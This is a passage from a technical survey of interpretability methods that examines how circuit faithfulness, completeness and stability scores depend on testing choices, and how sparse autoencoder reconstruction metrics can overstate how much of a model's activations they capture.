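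*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying components with strong negative effects, because including such a component in the circuit lowers faithfulness and worsens the CMD. This is a reasonable objection to using CMD to rank methods. For an audit, the penalty makes sense, because a circuit that includes components that suppress the behaviour but too few of those that produce it does not reproduce the behaviour.

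In the original benchmark, the best methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients or trained a mask that selects which components to keep. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) combined several such methods and reached the best CPR and CMD on the leaderboard during the shared task.

By autumn 2026 no single method led on both CPR and CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method, JuntaLearner, with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. Its average CMD works out at about 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

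Both areas also give equal weight to equal ranges of size, so circuits with 50–51% of the components count as much as circuits with 1–2%, even though almost any method recovers the behaviour with half the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two curves for a subject-verb agreement task. In the first, even the smallest circuits recover the behaviour, while in the second, faithfulness stays at zero up to about 1% of the components and then rises above 1. The first is more useful for explanation, since nobody can interpret half a network, but the second scores better on both CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and CMD (0.05 against 0.06). When they instead averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale and capped faithfulness at 1, the first curve scored higher (0.76 against 0.59).

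### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain the gap between the two scores with three ways in which components can combine. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER sums their separate effects. With two components, A and B, the strength of the behaviour is:

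| Working components | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher's circuit contains A but not B. Its faithfulness is the value with A only, and its completeness is the value with B only. An auditor needs both scores to detect the missing half of the mechanism in both gates. For the OR gate, faithfulness is a perfect 1, and the omission shows up only in the completeness score, which is also 1 because the behaviour survives without the circuit. For the AND gate, completeness is a perfect 0 because removing A is enough to stop the behaviour, and the omission shows up only in the faithfulness score, which is also 0.

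A circuit can get perfect scores on both measures and still be missing a component. Suppose a behaviour needs any two of three components, A, B and C. A circuit of A and B produces the behaviour in full, and removing both from the model stops it, so the circuit gets the perfect scores of 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. But the model also uses C. The original test by Wang and colleagues would reveal this. After A is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has only B and fails, while the model still has B and C and succeeds. Their test is more demanding than the simpler score because it covers every subset of the circuit, while the simpler score requires only one removal. For the same reason, nobody can run their test in full on a circuit of 26 heads.

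Chen and colleagues also show that the usual way of finding circuits tends to miss backups. Most methods start from a normal run and disrupt one connection at a time, so they may discard the inputs of an OR gate. Methods that start from a disrupted run and restore one connection at a time may instead discard the inputs of an AND gate.

They combined both directions on three tasks in GPT-2 small. With the number of connections held equal, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the usual ones, but removing them damaged performance more. The usual circuits also varied more between random seeds, as one would expect if chance partly determines which half of an OR gate a method keeps. In the name task, OR gates almost always joined components that do the same job, while AND gates typically joined components with different jobs.

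### Self-repair and the effect of removal

Backups can come from self-repair as well as from a fixed OR gate. In self-repair, other components change what they do after a removal and make up for the loss, as the backup name movers did. Other researchers have called this the Hydra effect and found that ablating an entire layer can trigger it in later layers.

Self-repair can reverse a ranking of components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed each group of heads separately from GPT-2, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and their backups an effect of 0.74. They then repeated the test while holding later components at their original values, so that those components could not compensate for the removal. This time the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

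The right pair of figures depends on the question. Blocking the compensation helps show which heads normally supply the answer. The travel company needs the figures that include self-repair, because the other components in its live system will be free to compensate, so it would get the smaller effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore report removal separately from faithfulness. Their "kill" score is the share of performance lost when they patch the circuit with activations from an altered prompt, which amounts to one minus the completeness score. To get a "net" score, they subtract the average damage that the same removal does to the model's other tasks. Without this correction, components that the model needs for every task would appear to explain any particular behaviour very well.

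They tested attention heads in three models on five tasks, and averaged each score over circuit sizes on the logarithmic scale:

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, a gradient-based estimate | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

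The first three methods are nearly tied on faithfulness, but Matryoshka attribution is well behind on the other two scores. This is because it learns by keeping a set of components and patching the rest, which is what faithfulness measures, while JuntaLearner learns by patching the set itself. In one model, Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three tasks, meaning that removing those circuits harmed the other tasks more than the one they were supposed to explain.

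JuntaLearner accounts for interactions, but on average it does hardly better than patching heads one at a time. Its clearest advantage is speed on a large model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 15 minutes for a task, while patching every head took up to 97 minutes.

### How much published circuits cover

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on sentences that the researchers had not used to find them. The task is narrow, with sentences built from four templates, and the candidates were all neurons, so the score does not cover the attention heads. Specifying the connections as well as the neurons was much harder, and took about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8.

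The same paper includes a circuit for the Dallas question that Lindsey and colleagues put to Claude. An automatic search returned 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer. This confirms that the neurons affect the answer, but the researchers do not report what share of the behaviour the 23 reproduce.

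Coverage was far lower in Hanna and Mueller's (2024) *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, a study of garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards one interpretation but may turn out to have another. For example, "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long". Hanna and Mueller measured the logit difference between two such continuations and built circuits from sparse autoencoder features.

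| Model | Example of sentence type | Features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70m | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

A score of 0.07 means that the circuit recovered 7% of the difference in preference between the full model and its ablated baseline. Hanna and Mueller included all features from the first three layers of Gemma by default, which helped the circuit reach this score. They estimate that a score close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many to interpret by hand.

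Even so, switching a few features for subjects, objects and clause boundaries on or off in Pythia reversed the model's preferred reading, while doing the same to random features had no effect. Steering a behaviour with a handful of features is therefore no evidence that those features account for most of it.

The score of 3.48 means that the circuit's preference between the two continuations, measured from the ablated baseline, was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's. The circuit's 65 features mostly favour one continuation, and the full model contains others that favour the alternative. If the effects added up, the omitted features would have a combined effect of −2.48 on the same scale. Hanna and Mueller likewise conclude that they probably missed many important features on the opposing side. Their formula also averages a separate ratio for each sentence, so a few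 sentences on which the full model barely differs from its baseline may have inflated the result.

A score of 3.48 indicates worse coverage than 0.20 because it is further from 1, but under CPR it would be the best of the four. When Hanna and Mueller added more features to the Pythia circuits, faithfulness moved towards 1, but not steadily. A circuit's faithfulness could reach 1 while features are still missing if their effects happen to cancel out, so a good score at a single size is weak evidence that the circuit leaves little out.

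A list of every component in a range of layers can also explain almost none of a change in behaviour. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, a passage in one language and a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced activations at the end of the prompt with those from a run on a passage in another language, and measured how often the model switched to that language's symbol, minus the average rate for the other wrong symbols. Replacing the entire running vector at layer 42 produced an effect of +0.425. Replacing the outputs of all fourteen attention and feed-forward components in layers 36 to 42 produced an effect of +0.025, which is 6% as large and not distinguishable from zero.

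Mazaheri warns that this does not show that the fourteen components are irrelevant. They were added to a vector that still came from the original passage, and the network may never normally encounter that combination. Copying the vector at layer 33 had no detectable effect on the answer either. An AND gate between the earlier and later contributions would produce this pattern, but Mazaheri favours another explanation for the failure at layer 33: the original passage is still in the prompt, so later layers can read it again and restore the original answer.

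## How much do the scores depend on how the test is run?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing sentences with the right name has become a standard test case. In their own test, it achieved 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the same circuit in the same model in several other reasonable ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100% (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024). The 87% therefore depends on the choice of test as well as on the circuit.

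### Six choices in an ablation

A researcher who tests a circuit by ablation has to make at least six decisions:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, neurons or features |
| What to cut | A component's whole output (a node), its connection to one later component (an edge), or a complete path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
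| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit's description leaves out |
| Direction | Disrupt a normal run, or restore normal activations in a disrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of whole heads with averages at specific token positions. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead, the score rose, with a median well over 100%. This is awkward because the circuit's description lists connections and positions, so cutting at that level tests it most directly. Taking the replacement values from a single other prompt lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Averaging over more prompts raised it.

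The replacement value matters because an average, or a value from a similar prompt, removes only the information that varies between the prompts. Suppose the travel company's auditor replaces her three placating features with their average over the 500 forbidden refund requests. If the features are about equally active on all the requests, she changes almost nothing, and the rate of forbidden refunds stays near 60%. If she sets them to zero instead, the rate falls to 40%. Using the average measures how the features make the model treat one refund request differently from another, so she needs to set them to zero to measure what they contribute to all of the requests.

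Miller and colleagues found the same problem in tiny transformers compiled from written code, so researchers know exactly how they work. One of these models reports, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries nothing the model uses except each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt makes no difference, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys information the model needs. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods fell short. All three methods had searched with values from other prompts, or approximations to that test. When Miller and colleagues judged the methods against the circuit that is correct under this kind of ablation, and adapted two of them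 to search for connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

Later work on other models confirms that these choices matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) for circuits that copy a repeated sequence of words. When they replaced everything outside the circuits with values from another prompt, mean accuracy ranged from 0.42 to 0.96 across the models. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.68 when they used average values instead, and fell to near chance in the larger models when they used zeros.

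The researchers also compared two ways of keeping a circuit intact. In the largest model, keeping only the connections that the search had selected under every condition gave an accuracy of about 0.12. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved raised accuracy to about 0.97. The stricter, connection-level test gave the lower score here, although it gave the higher one for the GPT-2 circuit. An extra connection can help or hurt a behaviour, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

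### Dividing by a small number

The score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.2 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 500%, which average 290%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on most individual prompts.

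Averaging first is no help to someone who wants to explain a single answer. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers one multiple-choice question at a time. The usual normalised score is the faithfulness formula given earlier, with the model's result on an altered question in place of its result with everything ablated. The altered question lacks the key information, so the denominator is the difference that this information makes to the model's result. Each result is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. On simple tasks the score usually falls between 0 and 1, but on exam questions it often did not. Three marketing questions show why:

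| Question | Model | Model on altered question | Circuit | Normalised score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, removing the key information changed the model's result by only 0.12. The score divides by this change, so the circuit's difference of 0.14 from the model's result became an error of more than 100%. On question 2, the model did better without the key information, so the divisor is negative and the circuit scores above 1 even though it favours the right answer less than the model does. On question 3, the model favoured the right answer even without the key information, possibly because it prefers options in certain positions, while the circuit favoured the wrong answers.

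Wu and Barez propose normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF) instead, which is the last column of the table:

NDF = 1 − |model − circuit| ÷ |model − model on altered question|, or 0 if this is negative

This equals 1 minus the distance between the old score and 1, with a minimum of zero. It treats overshooting and undershooting alike and stops a single question from dominating an average. However, the denominator can still be small. On question 1, a circuit that came within 0.03 of the model would score 0.75 and one that was 0.12 away would score 0, although both gaps are small in terms of probability. The score of 0.68 on question 2 is also hard to interpret, since the alteration had improved the model's answer. Reporting the denominator alongside the score would reveal both problems.

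By this measure, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on an average exam question. Wu and Barez found these circuits by generating many candidates and keeping the best. On astronomy questions, a standard search method needed about 26% of the connections to do better than a random selection. So how concentrated a behaviour appears depends partly on how thoroughly researchers search for circuits.

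### Different prompts, different circuits

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. A typical search measures each connection's effect on a sample of prompts, averages the effects, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. Another sample would give slightly different averages, and a small difference can change which connections are kept.

In GPT-2 small, they found that the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a popular shortcut, which estimates effects from gradients, it often exceeded the mean. They then drew 100 new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original prompts, a procedure known as bootstrapping, and repeated the whole search on each one. To compare the resulting circuits they used the Jaccard index:

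Jaccard index = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in at least one

Across three models and three tasks, circuits found from bootstrapped datasets had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. This index is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. Bootstrapping may exaggerate the variation between circuits, because each new dataset repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the original ones. The average index was 0.790 for circuits from freshly generated prompts and 0.799 for circuits from paraphrased prompts.

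The settings of the search could matter much more. Méloux and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task about choosing a later year. When they changed how the search combined effects across prompts and which replacement values it used, the index fell to 0.086, so the two circuits had almost nothing in common. Yet one disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts and the other on 19%, so comparing their error rates would not have revealed the difference. The lowest index in these tests, 0.071, came from the name task, but it is weaker evidence because the circuits there had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts or more.

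Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and offer a guarantee. Their procedure deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, runs a circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes components that the search almost always selects, excludes those it almost always rejects, and abstains on the others, which also stay out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, none of the definite decisions would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

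r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting an example and τ is the proportion of runs that must agree. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the settings for most of the image experiments, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. The paper also reports guarantees for up to 59 edits on larger datasets. Covering 59 edits requires p to exceed 0.988, so each run of the search uses little more than 1% of the examples.

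On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections. The image results show that a stable circuit can still be a poor explanation. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model 7%, so the circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour. Each circuit contained the parts for one type of object and was tested only on pictures of that type, so it could score highly just by being strongly biased towards that answer.

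### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits with few connections in common may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the copying task fixed and changing only how common the words were. They used four ranges of word frequency and a mixture, and ran the search three times for each in all five models, producing 75 circuits.

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency range. But a circuit from one search did about as well on the test prompts from another as on its own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the models. The connections that appeared only in circuits for one frequency range are weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. Adding them to the shared core improved accuracy on other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on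 their own, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three searches.

In every model but the smallest, the connections that the search selected in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A simple remedy may therefore be to repeat the search and keep the connections that most runs select.

To check whether the test could detect circuits that were not interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for each rule. In these models, the circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.211, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test can therefore detect different mechanisms,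 at least when they use different components. In the main experiment, it could have missed accuracy advantages of up to about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and it did not measure differences between features inside a component.

If an auditor compares a model before and after an update by searching each version once and listing the connections that appear in only one circuit, much of her list may be noise from the search. She would need to repeat the search several times on each version and check that the circuits differ more between versions than between repeated searches of the same version. Even then, a difference in connections would not show that the model computes its answers in a new way.

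### Comparing a circuit with chance

A score such as 87% is hard to judge without knowing what a random set of components would achieve. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turn the criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse.
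- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full model does.
- Minimality: removing any connection matters more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two from compiled models passed all three tests. The other four came from trained transformers. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The name circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the name circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

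The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better or worse but does not measure the size of the difference. A circuit that does slightly worse on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. A circuit can also pass because there were too few prompts to detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens.

Two less strict tests compare a circuit with random ones. The name circuit and the later-year circuit were both significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. Oddly, when the researchers removed connections by replacing their values with those from altered prompts, removing either circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This did not happen when they used zeros as the replacement values. Shi and colleagues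 conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### How small a change can erase an effect

Besides random circuits, another kind of control is an edit that leaves the components intact but disturbs the model in nearly the same way as removing them. Choosing the most similar edit requires a measure of similarity, and *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines how much the choice of measure matters.

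The main experiments use a language model fine-tuned on simulated logs of ordinary working days. It flags days whose logs it predicts poorly, since these may involve misuse such as copying confidential files. Angdembay trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, so its features describe something that fine-tuning changed. The explanation is the five features that were most active on days of misuse compared with other workers' days. In an exploratory analysis of a second dataset, with five simulated offenders, using a different comparison group changed much of the selection.

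The test has four steps:

1. Remove the features by setting their activations to zero, and measure how much worse the model predicts the log.
2. Build the control. Among edits no larger than the removal that preserve the five features and give the other active features the values they have after the removal, choose the one most similar to the removal.
3. Subtract the control's effect on prediction from the removal's effect. The difference is the effect attributed to the five features.
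4. Calculate how far the measure of similarity would have to change for this difference to vanish.

A measure of similarity gives each coordinate of the activation vector a weight. One standard measure weights all coordinates equally, and the other weights a change relative to the coordinate's typical size. The distance between two measures is the logarithm of the largest factor by which they disagree about the relative weight of two coordinates. The tipping radius is the distance at which the least favourable measure would erase the effect:

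tipping radius = 2 × |effect| ÷ sum of |rates|

Each rate is how fast the effect changes with the logarithm of one weight. In an invented example, the effect is 4 and four coordinates have rates of +10, −10, +5 and −5. The tipping radius is 8 ÷ 30, or about 0.27. Raising two of the weights by 14% and lowering the other two by 12% is enough to erase the effect. In one of the fine-tuned models, the two standard measures are 5.08 apart, so this radius would be about 5% of the gap between them.

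Angdembay ran the test 34 times on seven language models, including public models reading web text and security logs. In 33 runs, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the gap. Rebuilding the controls with the new measure and rerunning the model removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it.

Ordinary checks would have missed this. Random changes of the same size moved the effect by at most 11%, apart from five runs on fine-tuned models with small or uncertain effects. Real models have hundreds or thousands of relevant coordinates, so random changes to their weights mostly cancel out. Switching from one standard measure to the other changed the size of the effect, usually by less than half, but not its direction. An honest researcher who tried both would reasonably call the result robust, even though someone could deliberately make the effect disappear by using a measure that looks almost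 the same.

The 18% needs care because it depends on a distance that counts only the largest disagreement between weights, while the erasing measure changes nearly all of them slightly. With ordinary straight-line distance between the logarithms of the weights, Angdembay found that the erasing measure was 6.5% to 141% of the gap away. The clearest results come from public models. In most of the fine-tuned models, the effects were too small or uncertain to show that the change had erased them. The formula is also approximate, and some of the effect often remained at the calculated radius.

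Even a simpler comparison weakens the explanation for the main fine-tuned model. Relative to a control that removed five other features, removing the five features made the model's predictions worse, but the effect was smaller on days of misuse than on matched normal days. The model uses these features, but it doesn't rely on them especially for misuse.

### What more data and advance choices can fix

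Averaging over more prompts reduces sampling noise. If the standard deviation of a connection's effect is half its mean, the standard error of its average is 5% of the mean with 100 prompts and 1% with 2,500. A circuit search should then give more consistent results, except for connections very close to the threshold. More prompts won't make a circuit work on individual prompts where it fails, or enlarge a denominator whose true value is close to zero.

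The tipping radius needs a different remedy, because only someone who knows the outcome can find the damaging measure. Angdembay recommends that auditors choose the measure before they see any results and report the radius with the effect. Auditors can also decide in advance on the replacement value, the order of averaging, the search settings and the comparison group. This prevents them from picking the most favourable score, but two auditors who commit to different tests may still get different scores from the same circuit.

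For questions about an update, the definition of the explained share already determines the replacement value, the directions to test and the order of averaging. The auditor must still decide how finely to divide the model and whether to restore whole components or single connections.

Collecting more data or making choices in advance can't make an explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability caused by limited data from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well no matter how many prompts are used. The copying experiments are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. An auditor who has tried several defensible tests should report the range of results. The travel company would plan differently if it knew that its 40% figure had been 25% under one reasonable test and 55% under another.

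## How much of a model's activations do learned features capture?

Attention heads and neurons are parts of the model itself, but the features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are learned in a second round of training and reproduce the model's activations only approximately. An auditor who looks for causes among these features can't find any that the SAE missed. Researchers usually report the missing part of the activations as a fraction of variance, which can look small even when the SAE has missed a lot.

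### Training and scoring a dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which uses those strengths to rebuild x from the dictionary's directions:

strengths = σ(encoder weights · x + encoder bias)

x̂ = decoder weights · strengths + decoder bias

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, give the basic training objective:

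training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × number of active features

A larger penalty weight λ leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths instead of using a penalty. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar collection for the Qwen models, keeps 50 or 100 features per token from dictionaries of about 32,000 to 130,000.

The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained:

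FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average. "Variance explained" is 1 − FVU.

As McDougall and colleagues point out, FVU ignores what the errors do to the model's predictions. To measure that, researchers splice the SAE into the model: they replace the activations at one layer with the reconstructions, let the later layers run, and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. The measure of prediction is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token), in units called nats. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) turns the result into a percentage, which *From States to Dynamics* (2026) still uses in an equivalent form:

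loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstructions − normal loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The denominator of loss recovered is usually large, because setting a whole layer's activations to zero ruins the model's predictions. Suppose the loss is 2.5 nats normally, 2.6 with reconstructions and 10.5 with zeros. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.1/8, or about 99%. But with the extra 0.1 nats of loss, the model typically gives the right token about 10% less probability than it does with its original activations. McDougall and colleagues report the increase in loss, which is easier to interpret than the percentage.

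Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this increase for their own SAEs in nine models. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 nats, which corresponds to an 8% to 21% lower probability for the right token.

### One direction can hold nearly all the variance

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the activation vector take enormous values at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about. They also account for most of the variance, because variance squares distances. If one token in 100 lies 100 times as far from the average as the others, it contributes 10,000 units of squared distance, while the other 99 tokens contribute 99 units in total.

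Delisle and Tan examined the middle layers of ten models. The single direction with the most variance, known as the first principal component, held between 70% and 99.9% of the total. Their SAEs rebuilt this direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of the reconstruction error lay elsewhere. Call the direction's share of the variance w, and call everything outside it the content. The errors along the direction and outside it are perpendicular, so their squares add up:

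FVU(total) = w × FVU(direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(content)

If FVU(direction) is close to zero, this gives

FVU(content) ≈ FVU(total) ÷ (1 − w)

The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model they checked. Suppose an SAE perfectly reconstructs one direction that holds 97% of the variance but misses a third of the other 3%. The total FVU is then 0.03 × ⅓ = 0.01, and a paper would report 99% of variance explained.

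| Model | Variance in the main direction | FVU (total) | FVU (content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 22% |

The Qwen dictionaries capture the least content of the four, even though they score far better than the Gemma ones on the usual measure, explaining 99.96% of the variance. They still capture more content than the same number of principal components. When Delisle and Tan described each token's content with the 64 best-fitting principal components instead of 64 learned features, the components missed 47% of the content in Qwen.

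Other researchers' dictionaries suffer less from this problem. Delisle and Tan also tested several public collections on text from Wikipedia:

| Model | Active features per token | FVU (total) | FVU (content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Gemma Scope 2) | 20–62 | 5–26% | 11–36% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 35–127 | 12–29% | 13–39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29–35 | 32–42% | 32–44% |
| GPT-2 | 32 | 15–18% | 15–18% |
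| Qwen3 8B (Qwen-Scope), extreme tokens excluded | 50 or 100 | 21–33% | 21–34% |

A typical current dictionary therefore misses between a tenth and two fifths of the content. Content FVU and total FVU are close for GPT-2 because OpenAI, which trained those SAEs, first rescales every activation to the same length. On the original activations, one of these dictionaries had a content FVU about 11 times its total FVU.

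Qwen-Scope left extremely large activations out of the training data. In the row above, Delisle and Tan likewise excluded about 0.8% of tokens. With those tokens included, the SAEs at one early layer had a total FVU slightly above 1, so they reconstructed the activations worse than guessing the average would. An auditor who uses such an SAE has no account of what the model does at the excluded tokens.

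The main direction affects the model's predictions. Fixing it at its average value raised the loss of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.6 to 8.4 nats. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, however, setting the direction to its average value for each position in the text restored the normal loss almost completely. Those two models' predictions therefore depend on the direction, but little on how it varies between texts. An SAE can thus get nearly all of its score from reconstructing something that is much the same in any text.

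### Important features that do not recur

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different start gives a different dictionary. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that about 70% of features had no counterpart in a second run on the same model and data. They tested the expectation that the features that matter most to the model are the most stable. They set each feature to zero, ranked the features by how much the loss rose, and looked for a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in another run's dictionary.

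In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models.

This happens because a TopK SAE can rebuild the main direction in more than one way. It can use one feature that points exactly along it, or several that point partly along it and partly sideways, as long as the sideways parts cancel. Suppose the activation has a length of 100 along the main direction, and the SAE rebuilds it from two features that each point 80° away, on opposite sides. Each feature needs a strength of about 288 to contribute its half, and together they rebuild it exactly. If a researcher removes one, the other's sideways part, with a length of about 284, is no longer cancelled. The resulting activation is unlike any the model has processed before, and its predictions get much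 worse. The removed feature therefore looks very important, although another run could have used a different pair.

To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lay outside the main direction. This alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models for which they highlight the result. The features that split the main direction among them made up about 1% of each dictionary but accounted for up to 66 times that share of the total measured importance.

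The problem depends on the model and on the type of SAE. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the main direction is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. With an older type of SAE that penalises the sum of the feature strengths, 95% to 100% recurred in every model, because two oblique features need more total strength than one aligned feature.

Delisle and Tan fix this by subtracting the main direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring top-50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it also reduced the content FVU from 33% to 22% and the increase in loss from splicing by 44%. In the other models, the content FVU fell by less than 5% of its original value. Someone with an existing dictionary can get similar stability by excluding from the ranking any feature that points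 even slightly along the main direction.

The filtered rankings also selected features that were more useful for editing. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five features chosen from the top 50. They never succeeded with the original ranking, but with the filtered ranking they succeeded in 9% of cases in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B.

After the repair, between 32% and 56% of all features in the dictionaries still had no match in another run. The travel company's auditor should therefore train her SAE at least twice and check that her three features for placating angry customers appear every time.

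Even a feature that recurs may not be one the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations made by adding up known features. Three common types explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features, while TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Shi and colleagues' survey of superposition describes SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

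### What the reconstruction error contains

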